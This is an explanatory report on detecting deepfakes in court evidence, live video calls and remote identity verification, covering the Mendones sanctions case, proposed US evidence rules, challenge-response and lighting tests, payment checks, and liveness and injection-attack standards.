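A California judge had to consider many of these clues in 2025, in a civil case against the property company Cushman & Wakefield. The plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, had no lawyer. In March they asked the court to decide the case in their favour without a trial, and their exhibits included videos that appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas, giving testimony.

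eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the order at length. Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious of two videos because the speaker's face lacked expression and the picture seemed to loop. She compared them with a third exhibit, which she accepted as a genuine video of Haas. The accent, rhythm, pauses, gestures and choice of words were very different, and in the suspect videos the mouth didn't match the speech. She concluded that the speaker only roughly resembled Haas.

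At a hearing on June 12, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses shown in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable, according to EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence. In July, the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the exhibits and explain why she shouldn't end the case.

The metadata had a narrower use. It indicated that an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded one of the videos. Kolakowski used this to reject an attempt to shift the blame to Haas, because Apple's AI features require a much newer phone. She said that she was assuming the metadata was true. A forger can edit metadata, and even if this metadata was accurate, the phone's age would rule out only Apple's own AI features.

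Another exhibit was a still from a doorbell camera. The background was black and white but the man in front of it was in colour, so she found that someone had added him.

On September 9, Kolakowski dismissed the case to penalize the plaintiffs for intentionally submitting false evidence. They had contested her provisional ruling but didn't attend the hearing. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* notes that the dismissal was with prejudice, so they can't bring the same claim again. She decided not to refer them to prosecutors, calling that step "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial".

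The comparison with genuine footage was the strongest part of this reasoning, and it would still help against a better fake. The stiff face and mismatched lips would help less, because some current generators match lips to sound very closely. Kolakowski also suspected other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The case shows that a patient judge can catch a poor fake, but it gives little reason to think the same judge would catch a good one.

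### The liar's dividend

The opposite mistake is to reject a genuine recording. One cause is that once people know video can be faked, someone caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake and hope that enough people believe the claim. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the liar's dividend in their article *Deep Fakes*. They argued that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so well-meant warnings can help liars.

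They also described a riskier tactic, in which an accused person produces a fake that seems to contradict a true accusation. Unlike calling the genuine recording fake, this requires software.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals from a written report or a video, then saw made-up responses in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. Some responses stressed that it is hard to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents and appealed to loyal supporters.

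Both kinds of response raised support for the politician across party lines when the scandal was described in writing. They also worked better than an apology or silence. But they were largely ineffective against video. The false claims didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

The result for video is reassuring, but it may not last. The experiments were published in early 2024, before the current generators existed, and Chesney and Citron's argument implies that video will offer less protection against false denials as people see more convincing fakes. The experiments also measured only the immediate response to a single denial. A politician who repeats the claim for months, with help from friendly broadcasters, might persuade more people.

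Lawyers have tried the same tactic. In Lee v. City of Troy, a 2021 case in New York, defence counsel told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The jury found for the defendant, but a federal judge overturned the verdict. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Hany Farid said that similar claims about genuine police body-camera footage could gain acceptance in places where people distrust the police. Judges have mostly been unreceptive to such claims so far, according to Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn.

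When someone says a clip of them is fake, a newsroom can ask which part is false and where they were at the time. The person should be able to answer, and the examiner can check the answers in the same way as the clip.

### Proposed US evidence rules

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Testimony from someone who knows what the recording shows is usually sufficient. The jury then decides how much to believe.

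*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a possible new Rule 901(c) for alleged deepfakes. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules. Under the draft, a party that calls a recording a deepfake must first present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated at least part of it. If the party does so, the other side must then persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

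NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) explains that a rival proposal by retired federal judge Paul Grimm and legal scholar Maura Grossman has a similar first step but a different second one.

| Rule | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the recording must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a), in force | Nothing | Enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough evidence to find that AI fabricated it | That it is more likely than not authentic |
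| Grimm and Grossman | Enough evidence for a jury to find that AI altered or fabricated it | That its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger |

The difference matters most for doubtful recordings. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a video is genuine, and that a reasonable jury could decide either way. The jury would normally see the video under the present rule. Draft Rule 901(c) would keep it out if the challenger had met the first step. Under Grimm and Grossman's proposal, the decision would depend on how important and how damaging the video was.

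Under the draft's first step, a bare accusation wouldn't make the other side pay to prove that its video is real. The second step sets a higher standard because an honest witness may be fooled, and the committee's draft note says that such a witness's testimony won't ordinarily meet it. The draft doesn't directly address the liar's dividend, which the note describes as the risk that jurors stop trusting any evidence. According to the note, judges can already deal with that risk by excluding evidence that only spreads general doubt and by stopping lawyers from arguing without any basis that a recording is fake.

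The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed listing eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. They include odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa counts at most two that concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The list therefore resembles the order of work above, in which a recording's history comes before its appearance.

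A separate draft, Rule 707, would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. This seems to include a deepfake detector's score. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reached its result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to the case. That would be hard to show for a detector tested only on clean laboratory video.

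Neither draft is close to taking effect. An earlier version of Rule 707 was open for public comment until February 2026, but in June the committee's parent body sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) lists Rules 104 and 902 as the evidence rules now open for comment, until February 2027.

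The committee has not approved Rule 901(c) but plans to keep a finished text ready in case it is needed. It heard from technical experts in October 2026. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### Whether courts need a new rule

Pfefferkorn argues that the existing rules are flexible enough. Courts have dealt with faked photographs since the 1860s, when they were made by double exposure. A judge who worries about deepfakes can already refuse to let a witness vouch for a video unless the witness was at the scene. Lawyers also risk their careers if they knowingly offer false evidence, and she knows of none who has submitted a deepfake. People without lawyers have submitted them, as in Mendones, and judges have rejected them.

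In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges. Of the 931 who replied, only 15 said that a party had challenged a recording as a deepfake, and only five of those 15 thought rule changes should be considered.

The survey counted challenges, however, and a successful fake may never be challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case that one judge mentioned in the survey. An informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to a person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the deception became public only at the informant's sentencing for obstructing justice. It isn't known whether the informant used AI, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it.

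Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, wants judges to decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies suggest that jurors can't recognise deepfakes. She told Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". She is right about jurors, given how poorly people do in experiments, but judges might not do better by eye. The change would help mainly if they had expert advice and time to examine a recording's history.

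At the October meeting, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she didn't expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. Detectors trained on recent generators still find many of the fakes those generators make. But if she is right, both drafts would leave judges relying heavily on metadata, witnesses and records of who held the file.

A federal rule would also not apply to many of the most likely cases. Mendones was in a state court, which follows its own rules, and Brinsa cites a Virginia judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Many people in family court have no lawyer and can't pay for a forensic expert. A rule that requires evidence of fabrication before any inquiry could be hard on a parent who knows that a video is fake but can't afford to prove it.

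Greater reliance on a recording's history could disadvantage people who own only an ordinary phone. Pfefferkorn warns that if jurors come to expect signed files from $9,000 cameras, they may doubt genuine footage shot on a phone.

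## Verifying a person on a live video call

Someone on a live video call can test whether the caller is real by asking them to do something. Prerecorded footage, as in the Arup fraud, can't respond. A live face swap copies the movements of the person operating it, so an impostor can smile or nod on request. To expose a face swap, the request has to involve something the software draws badly.

### Asking the caller to do something

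In a challenge-response test, a person or program asks the caller to perform a randomly chosen action, then checks whether the action appears on the screen and whether the face stays intact. The choice must be random because a forger can prepare a polished response to an action they expect. *DF-Captcha* (2022), an early proposal, suggested asking the caller to press on their nose or turn around.

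For *GOTCHA* (2022), Mittal, Hegde and Memon filmed 47 people performing eight actions, such as turning the head, covering the face with a hand, putting on sunglasses and pressing a finger into the cheek. They then used three generators to produce about 55,800 fake clips of the participants impersonating one another. None of this took place on a live call.

Forty-three judges, who had first passed a short test on spotting flaws, rated a sample of the clips. The sample left out one generator because it failed most of the actions too obviously. The judges' ratings had an AUC of 0.89, and they were right about 81% of the time at the best-known threshold in the study. A program the researchers built had an AUC of 0.80, while two existing detectors performed close to chance. But the program scored each fake by comparing it with a genuine recording of the target performing the same action, which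 someone on a call wouldn't have.

The actions also made genuine people look a little more suspicious. The judges' average score for how fake a clip looked rose 12% for genuine videos and 25% for those from DeepFaceLab, the most convincing generator. Flashing a light at the face confused the judges most.

The program's strongest clue was usually that the action didn't appear properly. For example, a hand might vanish behind the synthetic face. Of the eight actions, covering the face with a hand was the most effective at exposing fakes, and turning the head was the least effective.

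By 2026, that order had changed for at least one tool. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* describes 108 live sessions, 36 of them genuine, in which six volunteers performed a median of six actions per session. An existing detector scored the video. Against the face-swap program FaceFusion, its AUC was 0.91 when the caller sat still and 0.84 when a hand covered part of the face. The researchers had turned on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands in front of the synthetic face, which may have caused the drop, but they didn't repeat the test with it off. The AUC was 0.94 when the caller turned or leaned their head, though with so few people the improvement could be due to chance.

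The detector worked much better when the researchers averaged its scores over all the actions. Its AUC was then 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the first two seconds, when the caller sat still. The study didn't include an equally long period of sitting still, so some of that gain may come from having more video to average. The complete system, which also checked that the caller had performed each action, missed 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. At that rate, a company could expect to reject about 110 of every 1,000 genuine callers.

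Mittal and colleagues also found that a series of actions helps against a better-prepared forger. They spent about three weeks training an improved version of DeepFaceLab on varied footage of its targets. It worked well for single actions, especially those that covered the face, but its flaws became obvious over a series of four, which took less than a minute.

Faster generators weaken these tests by removing the lag and dropped frames that sudden movement used to cause. They also leave time for extra processing, such as separating a hand from the face. Unusual head angles may remain difficult for longer, because speed can't make up for missing views of the target.

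The best action to request also depends on the kind of fake. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) suggests asking callers to fold a shirt, spill water or bounce an object. These actions could expose a portrait animated from one photograph, but a face swap still shows the operator's real hands and shirt. A request that involves both the face and an object covers more kinds of fake.

Callers also have to cooperate. When Mittal and colleagues asked 25 people what they would do to verify themselves in an online meeting, they were most willing to turn their heads and least willing to stick out their tongues or shine a flash at their faces. A junior employee may find it hard to ask a chief executive to do any of these.

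The voice on a call may be fake even if the face is real. *PITCH* (2024) applies the same idea to sound, with 20 tasks that include whistling, coughing and speaking while clapping. Only ten of the tasks proved useful against cloned voices.

### Changing the light on the face

A checker can also test a caller without asking for anything. The caller's screen shows the checker's video, so when that video becomes brighter, more light falls on the caller's face. Including the light from the room, the brightness of a patch of skin is roughly:

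*brightness* = *R* × (*S* + *A*)

*R* is the share of light that the skin reflects, *S* is the light from the screen and *A* is all other light. Suppose *S* rises from 20 to 40. If *A* is 80, the skin becomes 20% brighter, which a camera can easily measure. If *A* is 380, as it might be beside a window, the skin becomes only 5% brighter.

*Protecting Real-time Video Chat against Fake Facial Videos Generated by Face Reenactment* (Shang and Wu, 2020) describes a check based on changes in video brightness. The checker taps different parts of their phone's picture, which makes the camera adjust its exposure and so brightens or darkens the video it sends. Software then tracks the brightness of the lower bridge of the caller's nose for 15 seconds and looks for changes that match those in the checker's video. In a test with ten volunteers, the method accepted 92.5% of genuine clips and rejected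 94.4% of fakes.

Those results came from a 27-inch monitor. With a 13-inch laptop, the software accepted only about 85% of genuine clips, and a phone worked only when the caller held it about 10 centimetres from their face. Strong room light reduced the acceptance rate to about 80%. Webcams can also hide a change in brightness by adjusting their exposure, so Candice Gerstner and Hany Farid varied the colour of the screen instead in a 2022 test.

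The fakes in Shang and Wu's experiment were made without regard to the caller's surroundings. The researchers also considered a forger who reproduces the light correctly but late. When they delayed the light signal from genuine videos by 1.3 seconds, the software rejected about 80% of them, and the researchers thought few forgers could work faster than that. This is no longer a safe assumption, because current generators produce dozens of frames a second. Face swaps may have another advantage, because they start with live video of an operator whose skin reflects the screen.

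Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, displayed a simple shape on a shared screen and looked for its reflection in the caller's corneas. The reflection appeared in genuine videos of two people but not in fakes made with two live tools. Both people sat about 30 centimetres from the screen, where the reflection covers about 256 pixels by the paper's estimate. By the same formula, it would cover only about 16 pixels at 60 centimetres, a more usual distance for a call. A generator could also be trained to draw the reflection, although using a new pattern each time would make that harder.

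A less disruptive version uses the light from whatever is already on the screen, such as a colleague's slides. In *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, Choi, Leung and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each of four people, after that person had watched about 30 minutes of video. The best model was right about 70% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "genuine". The researchers simulated fakes by pairing genuine faces with the wrong screen content instead of testing real deepfakes. A bright lamp near the face defeats the method, and software that changes the lighting in a video made it less accurate.

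Other researchers have tried different physical signals. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) makes the caller's phone vibrate, because the vibration may not blur a synthetic face in the same way as a real one. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) estimates where on the screen the caller is looking.

### Delay as a clue

A fake needs time to process each movement. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, genuine callers took a median of 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-swap tools. The times overlapped, so delay alone distinguished genuine callers from fakes with an AUC of only 0.73. A slow connection or a hesitant caller could cause a similar delay.

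*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) models what happens as generators become faster. With a delay of 25 milliseconds, one test of the eyes' response gave an AUC of 0.72, and ten tests gave 0.97. With no delay, repeating the test didn't help. The model assumes that the delay varies independently from one test to the next, but a forger's computer may be consistently fast, in which case repetition would help less.

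### Detectors inside calling software

Makers of calling software are starting to offer automatic warnings so that users don't have to run tests themselves. Microsoft planned to add deepfake detection to Teams meetings in November 2026 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors*). Microsoft doesn't supply the detector, so each company has to choose an outside supplier and allow it to analyse the company's meetings (Loupia, 2026, *Microsoft Teams va vous avertir si un deepfake participe à votre réunion*). The quality of the warnings will therefore vary between companies, and each company has to decide whether to let an outsider process confidential conversations.

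Zoom is building its own detector, which it expects to release in December 2026. It will analyse the picture and sound during the call and show a level of confidence that someone altered them outside Zoom. Sugue (2026), in *Zoom unveils AI governance tools for businesses users*, reports that Zoom is marketing it for recruitment, customer calls and meetings, but gives no accuracy figures.

Live calls are difficult for detectors, partly because of compression and bad connections. *Ваш начальник*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), adds that blurred backgrounds and poor light cause flaws in the video, and that users will ignore or turn off a detector that keeps reacting to these flaws. The article describes a detector whose developers degraded its training material so that it would cope better with them. It runs on a powerful laptop, so the user doesn't have to send the conversation to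 another computer for analysis.

Most participants are genuine, so many warnings will be false. A warning should lead to another check instead of ending the call automatically. People should still check a payment when no warning appears.

### Checks that do not use the picture

Lyu expects scammers to use avatars that respond in real time, and argues that the main defence will have to shift away from human judgement. For payments, the most useful alternatives are older checks that test whether the caller controls something belonging to the real person, such as their phone. A more realistic face doesn't give an impostor access to that phone.

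| Check | What an impostor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a number already on file | Control of the real person's phone line | The employee uses a number from the meeting invitation, or the fraudster has changed the one on file |
| A second approver who wasn't on the call | A way to deceive two people separately | The approver relies on the first employee's word |
| A code word agreed in advance | The word | Someone stored it in a mailbox that the fraudster can read |
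| A signed-in account | The password and any second login step | The fraudster has taken over the account, or nobody notices that the caller joined as a guest |

These checks are strongest when they don't share a weakness. A call-back through the same messaging account that sent the request adds little, because a fraudster who has taken over the account will answer. If both approvers attended the fake meeting, the same deception may fool them both. Whoever asks for a code word shouldn't say it first, and the group should replace the word once someone has used it on a doubtful call.

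Identity companies now offer stronger checks than a signed-in account. *Zoom can now tell you for sure* (Hale, 2026) reports that World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has brought its ID verification to Zoom. The title overstates the certainty, because any such system depends on how it first enrolled the person and who controls their device now. A verified identity also doesn't show that a payment is legitimate.

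The most common weakness is probably that people skip the check. Fraudsters say the request is urgent so that checking seems too slow, insist on secrecy to exclude the second approver, and impersonate a senior manager so that asking for proof seems insulting. Training helps, but it leaves the decision to one person under pressure. It is safer to have the bank or payment system refuse any large transfer until two people have approved it from separate accounts. Senior managers also have to accept call-backs about their own requests, since fraudsters are most likely to impersonate them.

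### A payment request, step by step

Suppose a chief financial officer appears on a video call and asks an employee to pay $400,000 to a supplier's new bank account by the end of the day. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The employee says that the payment needs the usual checks and ends the call | 1 |
| The employee finds the officer's number in the staff directory | 2 |
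| The employee calls the officer, who has to state the amount and the recipient without prompting | 5 |
| The employee calls the supplier on the number in an existing contract to confirm the new account | 10 |
| A second approver, who wasn't on the video call, reviews the request and confirms it independently | 10 |
| The employee records the checks and releases the payment | 2 |
| Total | 30 |

If the officer doesn't answer, the employee holds the payment. An incoming call from someone who claims to be the officer doesn't count, because the employee didn't choose the number. The call to the supplier is necessary even if the officer is genuine, because a fraudster may have sent the officer false account details.

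Suppose the checks cost $50 in staff time and stop 80% of frauds. They are worth making if:

*chance of fraud* × 0.8 × $400,000 > $50

They therefore pay for themselves if more than about one such request in 6,400 is fraudulent. If the delay also led to a $500 late fee every time, the threshold would be about one in 580. For a $2,000 payment with no late fee, it would be one in 32, so a company might reasonably use a shorter procedure for small sums. The limit for the shorter procedure should apply to the total requested, because a fraudster can divide a large payment into many small ones.

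### Official advice for companies and families

The FBI tells businesses to confirm payment requests in person or by phone, and to verify any change of account details with the person who asked for it. In *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), the FBI and two other US agencies recommend identity checks during live communication, especially before financial transactions. They suggest one-time passwords or PINs, personal details and biometrics. The one-time code is the safest of these if it reaches the real person through a separate channel. Fraudsters can buy stolen personal details, and the face or voice used in a biometric check may also be fake.

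The Hong Kong police have suggested asking callers to cover part of their faces, but this check is now too weak to rely on alone.

The FBI advises anyone who has already paid to contact their bank immediately. The bank may still be able to stop or recall the transfer. In a 2025 case described by Antipov, a finance director in Singapore transferred about $500,000 after a Zoom call with fake colleagues, and the authorities later recovered the money.

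In December 2024, the FBI recommended that families agree on a secret word or phrase. A pet's name or a birthday is a poor choice because a stranger may be able to find it online. The US Federal Trade Commission advises people who receive a distressing call to contact the relative on a number they know, or to try another family member or friend if the relative doesn't answer. This works even if the family never agreed on a word or someone forgets it in a panic.

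## Verifying identity at a distance with a face scan

An employee who doubts a caller can phone the real person on a number already on file. A bank opening an account for a stranger has no such number, so it starts with an identity document and tries to establish that the applicant is the document's rightful owner. Specialists call this remote identity proofing.

### From document to account

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for this process. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide it into collecting evidence, checking that the evidence is genuine and linking it to the applicant. With a face scan, it usually works like this:

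1. The applicant photographs an identity document and enters details such as a name and date of birth.
2. Software looks for signs of forgery in the document and compares the details with reliable records.
3. The applicant takes a selfie, and a face-matching program compares it with the portrait on the document.
4. A liveness check tests whether the selfie shows a living person in front of the camera. A passive check only analyses the picture, while an active one asks the applicant to blink or move.
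5. If everything passes, the company opens the account and sends a notice to a confirmed address or phone number. The notice explains how to object, in case an impostor applied in the recipient's name.

The document check may be the weakest step. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), and only one of seven document-checking systems met the security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. NIST's limits are loose, allowing a system to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

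Face matching is more reliable. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met stricter goals. But look-alikes remain a problem. In the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between people from similar demographic groups as between random pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

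### Why a matching face doesn't prove presence

A face-matching program measures how closely two pictures resemble each other. A photograph or a good deepfake of an ID document's owner should therefore match the picture on the document, even if an impostor presents it.

NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. That rate measures how often the program confuses two different people, so it doesn't cover an impostor who shows the program a forgery of the right person's face. More accurate matching doesn't help, because developers of face generators also aim for a close likeness. NIST states that comparing faces does not prevent attacks with forged media.

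The liveness check is supposed to fill this gap, but it can do so only if the picture really came from the camera.

### Attacks in front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a photograph, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's picture before it reaches the face-matching software, so there may be nobody in front of the camera.

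Many liveness checks look for signs of a physical fake in front of the camera, such as the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or the edge of a mask. An injected video has none of these signs because it isn't made by filming a physical fake. A check that detects every printed photograph and screen can therefore still accept an injected deepfake. Asking the person to move doesn't solve this, because a live face swap copies its user's movements.

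Better liveness checks may encourage injection. Kévin Carta, director of the test laboratory CLR Labs, says in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best systems easily recognise a fake shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

Liveness checks still give some protection against injection. NIST notes that an attacker has to get the false video into the system and also make it good enough to pass the check, but warns that these checks don't stop every such attack.

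### Attacks accepted and genuine users rejected

Testers report two error rates for a liveness check. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. APCER corresponds to the share of fakes that a deepfake detector misses, and BPCER to its false positive rate.

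Most liveness checks produce a score, so a company can let fewer attackers through by rejecting more genuine applicants, or the reverse. Suppose 10,000 people apply for an account and 100 of them are attackers. The illustrative rates below are for one product at three settings.

| Setting | APCER | BPCER | Attackers accepted | Genuine applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7% | 1% | 7 | 99 |
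| Middle | 3% | 3% | 3 | 297 |
| Strict | 1% | 8% | 1 | 792 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops four more attackers and rejects 198 more genuine applicants, or about 50 for each attacker stopped. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one stops only two more attackers and rejects another 495 genuine applicants, or about 250 for each attacker. If staff review every rejection at a cost of $10, stopping each of the last two attackers costs about $2,500. That is worthwhile for a large loan but probably not for a library card.

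The answer also depends on how common attacks are. With only 10 attackers among the 10,000, the strict setting would cost about $25,000 for each additional attacker stopped. None of these sums include the cost of losing genuine customers who give up after a rejection.

### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 tests

The international standard for testing liveness checks is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection*, whose second edition appeared in January 2023. It defines the error rates and how laboratories should report them. It covers only attacks at the capture device, so a product can pass without being tested against injection attacks.

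Laboratories have to report APCER separately for each kind of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. ISO gives the example of two systems that face ten kinds of fake. The first detects every example of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so its average is 90%. The second detects 85% of each kind. Despite the first system's higher average, an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can fool it every time.

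ISO also warns that test results don't carry over to new kinds of fake and may not be reproducible in another laboratory. Testers can draw a representative sample of people to test face matching, but they can't do the same for attacks, because criminals haven't invented some of them yet. Results also depend on the tester's skill, so a rate of 0% means only that one team failed with one set of fakes.

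### What the injection standards add

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. It distinguishes the route by which false data enters a system from the false picture or video itself. A product can defend against either, for example by detecting that the data didn't come from a real camera or by recognising that the face is synthetic.

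CEN/TS 18099 sets out how laboratories should plan a test and rate the difficulty of an attack. The rating reflects the attacker's time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. Laboratories must also test genuine users, since a product could stop every attack by rejecting everyone. The specification doesn't evaluate cryptographic protections. It also excludes presentation attacks, so a buyer needs results under ISO/IEC 30107-3 as well.

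CEN provisionally approved the specification in October 2024. The approval initially lasts three years, and in late 2026 CEN asks its members whether the specification should become a full European standard. The laboratory iBeta began testing products against it in June 2026. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* described it as the only formal specification in operation for injection attacks.

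ISO is developing an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It was still a working draft as of June 2026, although Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gave 2027 as the planned year of publication. A separate ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will cover how to test whether a biometric system recognises deepfakes. It was then only an approved work item.

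| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing against presentation attacks | Published, second edition, January 2023 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Testing against injection attacks | Published provisionally, November 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Testing against injection attacks | Working draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 26655 | Testing of biometric deepfake detection | Approved work item, June 2026 |
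| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Identity rules for US government services | Final, July 2025 |

### What NIST requires

NIST SP 800-63-4 covers people who use US government systems, so it doesn't directly apply to an ordinary bank's customers. Face matching is optional at the first of its three assurance levels. The second level allows remote checks but requires stronger evidence, and the third requires a session with a trained member of staff at a controlled site.

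Providers that scan faces remotely must use a liveness check and keep the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7% in testing. Unlike APCER, IAPAR measures the complete system, so an attack counts as successful only if the fake passes the liveness check and matches the person it imitates. The biometric rules set no limit on how many genuine people the liveness check may reject.

To counter injection, NIST requires providers to use technical controls that increase confidence that a picture came from a real sensor. Providers must also analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, test their software on both forged and genuine examples, and report the share of forgeries it missed to the government services that rely on them. But NIST sets no maximum for that share, so two compliant providers could have very different miss rates.

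When staff check an applicant by video, the provider must include random requests, such as to move or to pass an object in front of the face. These requests have the same limits as those on an ordinary video call.

### Results from independent tests

The third phase of RIVR tested six active and 12 passive liveness checks against presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems but only one of the passive systems met the minimum threshold for attacks accepted. Eight passive systems met the threshold for genuine users rejected, so most of the passive systems were convenient for genuine users but accepted too many attacks.

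Applied to the earlier example of 100 attackers and 9,900 genuine applicants, the published rates for three of the better systems would give these results:

| System | APCER | BPCER | Attackers accepted | Genuine applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | About 2 | Fewer than 50 |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | About 3 | About 475 |
| Unnamed system, active | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 594 |

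Paravision (2026) announced that its product had outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience. It did outperform Idemia's, the active system that met every threshold, but the unnamed system accepted no attacks. Paravision's result shows that a product can improve on both error rates at once, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a secure system must have a high rejection rate.

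A system that performs well in good light can perform badly in poor light. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The suppliers had set the systems to reject about 1% of genuine people. The researchers counted a system as successful if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on each of three phone models.

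| Conditions | Systems that met the 3% benchmark | Average share of genuine selfies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Automatic capture, without guidance | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Low light, with staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 14% |

One system rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and only 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. A supplier's average could easily hide this difference between phones. Howard and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the systems accepted, so the system that passed in all three conditions could still be insecure.

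Complete products reject more people, because any step can fail. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) had 3,991 people try five products on their own phones. Four rejected 10.5% to 15.8% of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

Failure rates above 10% among genuine applicants are unsurprising, because applicants must pass every check. Suppose the document check rejects 10% of genuine applicants, face matching rejects 1% and the liveness check rejects 3%. If these errors are independent, about 86% of genuine applicants pass all three (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97), and nearly 14% fail on the first attempt.

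Fatima and colleagues also found that one product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The results cover the whole process, so they don't show whether the liveness check or another step caused these differences. NIST now requires that face matching perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population.

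### Suppliers' results on injection

None of RIVR's three phases tested injection detection, and the available figures come from suppliers. FaceTec's *3rd Party Testing Report* (2025) lists one laboratory test in which its product rejected all 48 injection attacks and another in which it detected every attack, across more than 40 types. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but FaceTec published the summary, and a supplier has little reason to publicise a failure.

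A system that rejects all 48 attacks in a test could still accept as many as 6% of attacks in use, at 95% confidence, if the test attacks were a random sample of those a bank would face. But real attackers don't choose at random, and they can repeat whatever works. A buyer should ask for the full report, including the product version, the difficulty of the attacks and the share of genuine users rejected in the same test.

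### Checking the device and the camera

Some of the best defences against injection check the device rather than the face. An app can look for signs that someone has tampered with the phone or replaced its camera feed. NIST also recommends device attestation, in which protected hardware typically signs a statement about the device's condition for the provider to verify. A more realistic deepfake doesn't make that signature easier to forge. But a genuine camera on an intact phone can film a mask, so the liveness check is still necessary.

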